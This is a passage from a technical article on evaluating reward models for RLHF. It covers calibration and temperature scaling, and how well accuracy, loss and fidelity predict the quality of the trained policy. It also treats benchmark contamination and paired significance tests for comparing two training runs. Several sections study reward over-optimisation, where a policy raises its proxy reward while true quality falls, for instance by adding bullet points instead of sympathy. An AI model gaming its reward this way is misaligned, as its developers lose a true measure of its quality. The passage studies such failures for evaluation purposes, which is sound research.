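Hard labels worsened cross-entropy in five of the six comparisons and raised accuracy in two. In the first row, accuracy rose by almost 14 points while the loss rose far above chance level. The larger margins did not help in reinforcement learning either. With reward models trained on MultiPref, hard and soft labels gave similar results in best-of-n sampling, but the policy trained against the hard-label model soon deteriorated according to the gold reward model.

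A large mean difference can also come from a few easy pairs, as with model Q. Its median difference is −0.1, compared with 0.75 for P. A developer can detect this by looking at the median or the whole distribution of differences.

### Putting two runs on a common scale

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among all pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that answer 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use a common measure called expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. If 600 predictions average 90% but come true 75% of the time, and 400 average 60%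 and come true 60% of the time, the error is

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

Temperature scaling corrects a model that is uniformly overconfident or underconfident. The developer replaces σ(d) with σ(cd) and chooses the positive number c that gives the lowest loss on pairs not used in the final test. Accuracy stays the same. For illustration, fitting c to the four example pairs gives 0.96 for P and 0.32 for the tripled version. Both then have a loss of 0.557 and a margin of 0.60, so the tripled version's extra loss of 0.268 came entirely from its scale.

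For Q, the best factor is 0.42, which lowers its loss from 0.558 to 0.539 and its margin from 2.43 to 1.01. Q now beats P on both measures, though it still orders only one pair in four correctly. Putting the scores on a common scale removes the advantage of inflated scores, but one easy pair can still influence the result. The rescaled loss describes the reward model used to train the policy only if the developer applies the same factor to the scores used in reinforcement learning, or normalises those scores in some other way.

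In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fit two numbers instead of one. They trained reward models on users' reactions in real conversations with chatbots. The scores always lie between 1 and 4, so the difference d between two scores cannot exceed 3, and the plain sigmoid could never give a probability above about 95%. They therefore use σ(ad + b) as the model's confidence, fitting a and b on half of the test data and measuring calibration on the other half. If d is always the chosen score minus the rejected score, the chosen answer wins every time by definition, and the fit can drive the loss towards zero by raising b. Randomising the order of the two answers or leaving out b prevents this.

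Peng and colleagues report that accuracy rose with the score difference, and they describe the model as well calibrated. The rise is weaker evidence of calibration than it may seem, because it would remain however the scores were rescaled. A model that is right 60% of the time when it predicts 90%, and 70% when it predicts 99%, is overconfident, yet its accuracy still rises with its confidence.

Another way to remove scale is to compare the two reward models directly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a distance between reward functions that ignores positive rescaling and certain changes that don't affect the best policy. For reward models that score whole answers, a developer can apply the same idea by subtracting each prompt's average score and computing the correlation ρ between the two models' remaining scores. The distance √((1 − ρ)/2) is 0 for P and its tripled version,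 and 1 for two models with exactly opposite preferences. It measures how much two models differ, but a developer needs a trusted third reward function to learn which is better.

A reward model can be well calibrated and still be unable to choose between answers. On RewardBench 2's groups of four answers, a model that gave every answer a 25% chance would have a calibration error of zero. Thies and colleagues measured calibration for the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's leaderboard, leaving out the Ties domain. Models with lower calibration error tended to have higher scores. The correlation was strongest in Focus and Safety and weakest in Math and Precise Instruction Following. The researchers suggest that in the last two domains a small mistake can make a whole solution wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether the answer is correct.

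Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If most reward models give their top answer a probability near 95%, one that is right 80% of the time will have a smaller calibration error than one that is right 60% of the time, even if its probabilities are no better a guide to which answers are right. The published formula needs checking before anyone repeats the comparison. It divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, so scores of 3, 1, −1 and −2 would give probabilities of 300%, 100%, −100% and −200%. Raising e to the power of each score first, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, gives 86%, 12%, 2% and 1%. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of poor calibration on the trained policy to future work.

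## Which measures predict the quality of the trained policy

Loss, accuracy and margin describe a reward model's scores on labelled pairs. Developers train reward models to get better policies, though, so one can argue that only the policy should count, even when accuracy on test pairs is high. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind LMArena's benchmark, takes this view. Its gold standard is to run the whole training process with the reward model and test the resulting language model.

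The main drawback of full training is that it is expensive to repeat for every reward model, so Frick and colleagues ran it for only a few and looked for cheaper measures that predicted the results. Accuracy was the best predictor, as described earlier. But they trained their language models with DPO, and Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, object that DPO uses a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new ones.

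The policy's quality also depends on things other than the reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, point out that a policy's bad behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault. The choice of starting policy can also change which reward model produces the better policy. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used several public reward models to train the same set of policies and averaged each policy's results over 20 benchmarks. Starting from InternLM3 8B, InternLM2-Reward-20B produced a slightly better policy than Skywork-Reward-8B (58.09 against 57.92). Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork-Reward-8B produced the better policy (49.22 against 47.70).

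The settings of the training algorithm matter too. Many algorithms subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the policy maximises r − βD, where r is the reward, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a reward model's scores are c times as large, the policy maximises

cr − βD = c(r − (β/c)D)

which has the same best policy as the original scores with a penalty c times weaker. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different policies at the same β.

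### The gold reward model and over-optimisation

Judging many policies with human annotators is slow, so most research on this question uses a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Researchers treat the scores of one large reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. They use it to label preference pairs, train smaller reward models on those labels, and optimise a policy with one of the smaller models. Because the gold reward model can score any answer, they can use it to measure the policy's quality throughout optimisation.

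Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, then levels off and falls, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. This over-optimisation also occurs in best-of-n sampling, where the usual formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

Accuracy can fail to predict the quality of the trained policy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is very bad but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the reward model. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling picks a bad answer 1.6% of the time with n = 16 and 63% of the time with n = 1,000.

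If errors are spread evenly instead, accuracy can predict the result of best-of-n exactly. Suppose the gold scores of a policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors. Let ρ be the correlation between its scores and the gold scores. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

gain from best-of-n = ρ σ mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values, about 1.77 for n = 16.

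| Accuracy | Correlation with gold scores | Gain from best-of-16, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.454 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.707 | 1.25 |
| 85% | 0.891 | 1.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 |

Under these assumptions, the gold reward never falls as n grows, and two reward models with equal accuracy are equally useful. Wen and colleagues also derive a relation between accuracy and over-optimisation by assuming that scores and errors are normally distributed. They find that real reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different degrees of over-optimisation, so real errors don't follow this pattern.

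### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels in each training set. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers optimised a policy with each reward model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm), and measured the policy's quality as

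(gold reward of the policy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward of a policy optimised with the gold reward model − gold reward at the start)

If a policy's gold reward rises from 1 to 3 after training with the gold reward model, but only from 1 to 2.5 after training with another reward model, the second model gives 75% of the possible gain.

The study measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimised the policies on the same 2,733 prompts. The table includes Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

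| Relation between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Average of 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate reward model | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Kendall's τ is the easiest of these measures to apply to a choice between two runs. If there are no ties, the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy in (1 + τ)/2 of comparisons, or 83% for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. The last row implies that choosing the most accurate reward model for PPO worked about as well as always getting the second-best policy. These figures average over easy and hard choices. It is harder to choose between two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, and Wen and colleagues found that policy quality varied widely among such models.

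Unexpectedly, sampling the test answers from the policy's own starting model lowered the correlation for best-of-n from 0.753 to 0.644 and raised it for PPO only from 0.610 to 0.648. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n had a chosen answer of middling quality and a rejected answer of low quality, while those for PPO had a chosen answer among the best and a rejected answer of middling quality. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, which moves its answers into the range where only the ordering of good answers matters.

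Test prompts should also resemble the prompts the policy will be used on, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects had a correlation of at most 0.343. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to other kinds. They also found that test sets with more answers per prompt predicted policy quality better, even when the total number of answers or the annotation budget stayed the same.

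The RewardBench 2 results described earlier also show a gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different base model from the policy's tended to produce worse policies than expected from their scores. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models could produce better policies than the most accurate ones. One possible reason is low reward variance, which slows learning.

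In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models did about equally well on test pairs like those in their training data but disagreed about the answers of policies optimised with one of them. A policy's score could therefore rise under the reward model used to train it without rising under another. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the models shared some of their errors.

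### Equal accuracy, different policies

Newer studies show this problem more clearly. Dou and colleagues trained two reward models called POLAR, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. In pre-training, it receives three answers to a prompt, two from one language model and one from another, and learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. The researchers then fine-tune it on human rankings.

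On preference tests the two sizes performed similarly. On science and technology questions, for example, the smaller beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 percentage points and the larger by 26.2. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the larger reward model always gave the better policy, but its lead varied a great deal:

| Starting policy | Average before training | With POLAR 1.8B | With POLAR 7B | Difference |
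|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 52.71 | 56.33 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.95 | 60.35 | 60.90 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.49 | 68.55 | 70.47 | 1.92 |

Differences of about half a point could disappear with another random seed, so the evidence for the larger model comes mainly from Llama and the larger Qwen model.

Dou and colleagues also report that validation loss falls as model size N grows, in proportion to N^(−0.0425). By this formula, going from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters would reduce the loss by 5.6%. But the formula comes from five other models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and the loss measures how well they recognise when answers come from the same language model. The 5.6% figure therefore does not show that loss detected an improvement that accuracy missed. Nobody compared the two POLAR models' losses on human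 preferences with the quality of their policies.

A further experiment is more informative because it changes only one stage of training: the researchers skipped the POLAR pre-training and fine-tuned reward models of both sizes on the same human rankings. These models remained competitive on preference tests, but the policies trained with them were clearly worse. For policies starting from InternLM3, the average score fell from 62.60 to 59.45 with the smaller reward model and from 63.18 to 60.76 with the larger.

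Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on LMArena's benchmark). The researchers used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

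The reward models differed in how often they made correct choices for the wrong reasons. For example, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with it could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair and check whether the reward model's reasoning agreed with it. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

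From this they compute a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the reward model makes the right choice for the right reasons. The score is 30.6% for RRM-32B on HelpSteer3 (0.747 × (1 − 0.59)) and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they tested, policy quality had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the fidelity score.

The contrast is striking, but it comes from seven reward models and depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published correlations imply an average benchmark score of about 54.8 for its policy, while the other six policies scored between 57.6 and 61.7. Leaving RRM-32B out and recalculating from the published scores gives a different picture:

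| Test set | Accuracy, seven models | Fidelity, seven models | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| LMArena's benchmark | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every test set, but accuracy no longer looks nearly useless. Fidelity was mainly useful for identifying one reward model whose policy went badly wrong, a failure that accuracy didn't reveal.

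Fidelity and policy quality also moved in opposite directions in some closer comparisons. When Lai and colleagues trained the 14B model further on preference labels alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its fidelity score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The resulting policy's average score was slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. Their own method, which rewards a correct choice only when the reasoning is also correct, raised fidelity to 54.0% and the policy's average to 61.7.

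An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so nobody can check its reasoning this way. A developer could still look for the same fault by testing whether its scores change with length or formatting when the content stays the same.

### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors that lower accuracy have no effect on reinforcement learning and that others speed it up.

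Their argument starts from the way training changes a simplified policy, in which each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. A higher logit makes the answer more probable. In the simplest case, the logit of an answer changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training makes an answer that scores below the average less likely, so a reward model error that only changes how far below the average it scores is usually harmless. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly affect training, whatever their scores.

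Some errors help because mediocre answers can trap a policy. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. The logits then change at these rates:

| Answer | Rate with the true rewards | Rate if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
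| Best | 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 | 0.30 × (−0.02) = −0.006 |

With the true rewards, the logit of the mediocre answer rises about 26 times as fast as that of the best answer. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, so it rarely writes the best one and learns very slowly to prefer it. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and answers that share no features. When the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the scoring error can do harm.

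The researchers used this theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misordered pair if the rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt. If that average is 0, a reward model that scores the chosen answer at −0.5 and the rejected one at −0.2 is not penalized. If it scores the rejected answer at 0.4 instead, the pair counts as an error. The measure requires sampling answers from the policy, and its value depends on the policy.

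A reward model that scores every test answer below the policy's average would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100% even if it ranked every pair wrongly. This could happen when the test answers are much worse than the policy's.

Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 public reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

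With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 0.8. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because it recurred with other prompts, another gold reward model and a GPT model judging the answers. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality much less well than accuracy on examples from the data used to train the policies. This finding and Wen and colleagues' results for best-of-n suggest that developers should draw test prompts from the policy's intended use.

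### What more preference data buys

A developer may also want to know how much a better-trained reward model improves the answers. Aouad and colleagues measured this for the amount of preference data. Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many normally distributed values. The highest of m such values is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a gain much larger than √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. The divergence K from the starting policy sets a separate limit of √(2K). The smaller of the two applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

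√(min(ln M, K))

This implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing too little leaves information in the data unused, while allowing too much makes over-optimisation more likely.

To test the formula, the researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. A linear function of √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these maximums with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels.

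√(ln M) grows slowly, and each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons adds slightly less than the one before. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises it by 0.42, going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by 0.37, and going from 60,000 to 600,000 raises it by 0.33.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because a linear function of ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts. They chose the best n using the gold scores, which a developer normally doesn't have. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers, but didn't train a policy.

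### Why the studies disagree

The correlations between accuracy and policy quality range from about 0.75 to below zero. The spread of accuracy among the reward models explains part of this. Suppose policy quality rises one point for each point of accuracy, and other influences add independent variation with a standard deviation of 6 points. If accuracy has a standard deviation of s points across the reward models, the correlation is

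s / √(s² + 6²)

This gives 0.80 for s = 8 and 0.24 for s = 1.5, although accuracy matters equally in both cases. Wen and colleagues deliberately spread out their models' accuracies by flipping labels, whereas the accuracies in Lai and colleagues' comparison ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3. Two training runs from one project often have similar accuracies, so comparing them is more like Lai and colleagues' case.

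Shang and colleagues chose public reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, so a narrow range doesn't explain their weak correlations. Those models also differed in base model, training data, size and scale of scores, any of which could affect the policy. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in their flipped labels. Accuracy probably predicts policy quality better across runs that follow the same training recipe than across unrelated models.

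Even the flipped-label experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Like disagreement between annotators, flipped labels reduce the score difference at which the loss is lowest. For pairs on which all annotators agree, that difference is 2.20 with 10% of the labels flipped and 0.85 with 30%. Flipping labels therefore lowers accuracy, but it also tends to shrink the margin and reward variance and raise the held-out loss on clean labels. Any of these other measures might have predicted the quality of the policies about as well as accuracy did.

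The studies also differ in how they define a good policy. Gao, Wen, Shang, Aouad and their colleagues judged policies mainly with gold reward models. This makes large experiments feasible, but a gold reward model may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, with the reward models under test, so a policy that exploits the bias appears to improve. Dou and colleagues and Lai and colleagues used benchmarks, which are closer to practical use but partly measure skills that depend little on the reward model. Frick and colleagues collected human votes, but the language models being judged were trained with DPO.

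None of these studies compares held-out Bradley-Terry loss with accuracy as predictors of policy quality for the same reward models. Gao and colleagues came closest. They expected reward models with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this. Aouad and colleagues used validation loss to choose a learning rate but did not test whether it was the right criterion. The theoretical case for loss as a proper scoring rule therefore has little direct support from trained policies.

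An experiment that separated loss from accuracy could show which better predicts policy quality. A researcher could train reward models from one base model and vary the number of epochs, the amount of data, the label noise and the random seed independently. Extra epochs are especially useful because they can raise accuracy while making the loss worse. The researcher would then measure each reward model's accuracy, loss, and loss after temperature scaling on the same held-out pairs. If only the unscaled loss predicted policy quality, the likely reason would be the scale of the scores, which a developer could correct by adjusting β.

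The researcher would next train policies from at least two starting policies with several seeds each, compare them at equal divergence from the starting policy, and have people judge a sample of the answers. This is feasible with small policies. Shang and colleagues' main comparison took 4 × 13 × 3 = 156 training runs, which is enough to test 26 reward models with two starting policies and three seeds.

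## How to compare two runs fairly

Most numbers in a training log can change even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers as before. The table shows what can cause such a change and when two values are still comparable.

| Logged number | Changes with the dataset | Changes with the batch setup | Changes with the loss formula | Changes with the score scale | Two values are comparable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
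| Training loss | Yes | Yes, through noise, averaging and terms computed over a batch | Yes | Yes | Both runs have seen the same number of pairs from the same data, in the first epoch, with the same formula and averaging |
| Held-out loss | Yes | Only through averaging or scoring errors | Yes | Yes | Both use the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the same test pairs |
| Accuracy | Yes | Only through averaging or scoring errors | No | No | Both use the same test pairs and the same rule for ties |
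| Margin | Yes | Only through averaging or scoring errors | No | Yes | Both use the same test pairs, after fitting the scale |
| Mean reward | Yes | Only through averaging or scoring errors | No | Yes, and with any added constant | Never between runs |
| Minimum and maximum reward | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and with any added constant | Never between runs |

The column on the loss formula covers only how each number is calculated. Training with a different formula also produces different weights, which can change every row.

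### Better data, a better recipe or a better checkpoint

A developer who asks which run was better may want to know which finished model to use, which training settings to keep, or which dataset to collect more of, and answering each question requires a different experiment.

A fair comparison is easiest when the developer only wants to choose the better of two finished models. The two runs can then differ in any way, including network size and amount of data, as long as the test is the same for both.

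To find the better of two recipes (the loss formula, learning rate, number of epochs and similar settings), the developer has to train both on the same pairs from the same base model. Both recipes also need the same amount of tuning. If the developer tries ten learning rates for one recipe and only one for the other, the difference in results partly reflects the extra tuning. When the batch sizes differ, the developer has to choose between training both for the same number of steps and training both on the same number of pairs.

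A fair comparison of datasets uses the same base model, tuning effort and rule for choosing a checkpoint. The number of pairs to train on depends on the purpose of the comparison. Training on equal numbers of pairs shows which dataset is more useful per pair, while training on all of each dataset shows whether a large, cheap dataset is better than a small, carefully made one.

### The procedure

1. Freeze one checkpoint from each run, chosen by the same rule.
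2. Score both on the same test pairs, with the same template, numerical precision and batch size.
3. Compute the plain Bradley-Terry loss without added terms, before and after fitting one scale factor on separate pairs.
4. Report accuracy by subset as well as overall.
5. Search both training sets for prompts that overlap with the test.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
7. Use both reward models for best-of-n sampling or a small reinforcement learning run, and judge the resulting answers.

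A run saves many checkpoints, so the same rule should be used to choose one from each run. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their WorldPM models on smaller preference datasets, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs from the same source. Taking the last checkpoint of each run would also be fair, but comparing the best checkpoint of one run with the last of another would not. The pairs used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't appear in the final test, because the chosen checkpoint's score on them can be partly due to luck.

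The template in the second step is the fixed text that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. In Interconnects' tests, the Beaver cost model had an accuracy of 45.2% with the correct template and 46.6% with a wrong one, so the mistake looked like an improvement (the padding and truncation settings may also have differed). If the two runs used different templates in training, each model needs the one it was trained with. The developer should save the prompt, the subset and both scores for every pair in a file, since all later calculations use it.

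The third step removes differences caused by the loss formula. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the loss for eight combinations of score difference and preference strength. For the same score differences, the average loss was 1.18 with the plain formula, 2.48 with a margin term and 2.36 with weights for preference strength.

If fitting the scale removes most of the gap between two losses, the runs differed mainly in how confident their scores were. Fitted and unfitted losses are not comparable. In their analysis of writing style, Wang and colleagues fitted a scale factor even when they did not control for style, so those losses are lower than the ones they report elsewhere for the same models.

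Accuracy by subset can show that a model's lead depends on where the test labels came from. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best model scored 85.7 on the harder chat section of RewardBench, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the three subsets with human labels, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on the three labelled by GPT-4. The Skywork model's training data included pairs labelled by GPT-4, which may explain the difference.

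Comparing runs subset by subset also makes chance findings more likely. RewardBench has 23 subsets, so even two equally good models would differ by more than two standard errors on about one of them.

### Overlap between training and test data

A model has an unfair advantage on a test if it has trained on the test's questions. Developers call this contamination, and they check for it by searching for word sequences that appear in both the training and test prompts. Lambert lists several cases found by searching for eight-word matches, including an overlap between the UltraFeedback training data and TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods.

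In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets and trained a reward model that reached first place on RewardBench. Lambert, writing as natolambert, later reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts shared at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt. Of these, 530 were in the code and mathematics section, where they made up 37% of the pairs.

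The overlap seems to have been accidental. Lambert traced it to Magpie Ultra, a dataset for which Llama 3.1 405B wrote user questions, starting from an empty conversation. He suspects Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced.

Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs and retrained their models with the same settings. The scores rose, so the overlap had probably not inflated the original scores much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found 42 overlapping prompts in their data, and retraining without them lowered their score from 93.7 to 93.3. They point out that even when the prompts match, the answers come from different language models, so a reward model can't simply memorise which answer is better.

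The overlaps a search finds depend on the matching rule. A seven-word match also flags unrelated prompts that begin with "I want you to act as a novelist". A longer match avoids this but misses more true overlaps, and either rule can miss a paraphrased question. A dataset is also clean only with respect to the tests it was checked against. *BiasReducer* (2026), a study of how to correct biases in reward models, started from 77,004 usable pairs in the cleaned Skywork dataset. It then removed overlaps with its own benchmarks, using a 13-word rule and a comparison of whole prompts, which left 66,850 pairs.

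When the training data are private, outsiders can only look for indirect signs that they include test questions. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested several Skywork models on 154 knowledge questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. These questions end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. He deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9% for the model trained on the most data, but by only 4.6 to 5.9 points for four others. He regards the larger drop as a sign of possible contamination, not as proof. The extra training data could have contained the same question format without the test questions. Wang also led the HelpSteer2-Preference project, whose models compete with Skywork's.

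A developer with access to both training sets can measure the effect of contamination more directly by comparing the runs separately on test pairs that overlap with the training data and on pairs that don't. If Run A leads only on pairs that overlap with its own training data, its lead is little evidence that it will do better on new prompts. Overlap can distort the comparison even when both runs used the same data, because a larger network or an extra epoch can increase memorisation.

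### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose a developer scores the models from Runs A and B on 2,000 common pairs. (All new figures for these two runs are invented.) A orders 76.5% of the pairs correctly and B orders 75.0%. If the two accuracies came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.765 × 0.235 / 2,000 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) = 0.0136

The gap of 0.015 is then about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the samples are not independent, because both models scored the same pairs:

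| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,435 | 95 |
| A wrong | 65 | 405 |

The models get the same result on 1,840 pairs, most of which are easy for both or hard for both. Only the other 160 pairs can show which model is more accurate. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √160, or 12.6. The observed difference gives

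(95 − 65) / √(95 + 65) = 2.4

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time, according to McNemar's test. For loss, the developer can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each pair and divide the average difference by its standard error.

Paired tests require item-level results, which most publications leave out. Such results are available for 188 models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark (Malik et al.).

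#### Pairs that share a prompt

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs with the same prompt often aren't. If a prompt is hard for B but not for A, A may be right and B wrong on every pair for that prompt. LMArena's benchmark includes 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. A prompt with 16 correct and 16 wrong answers gives 256 pairs, but far fewer than 256 independent pieces of evidence. Pairs from related prompts can also be dependent. RewardBench's coding section, for instance, repeats the same problems in six programming languages.

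The solution is to count by prompt. For each prompt g, let D_g be the number of pairs that only A gets right minus the number that only B gets right. The test statistic becomes

ΣD_g / √(ΣD_g²)

With one pair per prompt, this gives the same result as before. Now suppose that 144 of the 160 pairs form 72 groups of two, where both pairs in a group share a prompt and favour the same model, and the other 16 pairs each have their own prompt. The sum of squares is 72 × 4 + 16 × 1 = 304, and the statistic falls to 30/√304, or about 1.7. The evidence for A is much weaker, even though the counts are still 95 and 65.

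Bootstrapping gives a similar answer and also works for loss and margin. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, includes all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the difference between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

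#### Variation between seeds

These tests treat the two checkpoints as fixed. They can show that A's checkpoint is better than B's on prompts of this kind, but not that A's recipe or data would produce the better model again. A second run with another random seed would give a different model, and accuracies in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments varied by one or two points between seeds. Adding test pairs makes the comparison of the same two checkpoints more precise, but doesn't measure the variation between seeds.

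If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between the averages of k runs per recipe has a standard error of √(2/k) points. A gap of 1.5 points is then 1.1 standard errors with one run per recipe, even if the test set is infinitely large, and 2.1 with four. The standard deviation is also uncertain with so few runs, so a cautious developer would want a few more.

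Suppose three seeds give accuracies of 76.5%, 75.1% and 75.8% for A and 75.0%, 76.0% and 74.9% for B. The averages differ by only 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. The developer can still use A's first checkpoint, which did best on the common pairs, but has little evidence that A's training was better. A developer with only one run of each can draw conclusions only about those two checkpoints.

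### When the training data differ

Runs A and B trained on different datasets, so each has an advantage on held-out pairs from its own source. A fairer test uses both held-out sets and a third that resembles neither dataset. The table continues the example with plain Bradley-Terry losses:

| Test pairs | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| A's held-out set | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| B's held-out set | 0.47 | 0.45 |
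| Neutral set | 0.50 | 0.52 |

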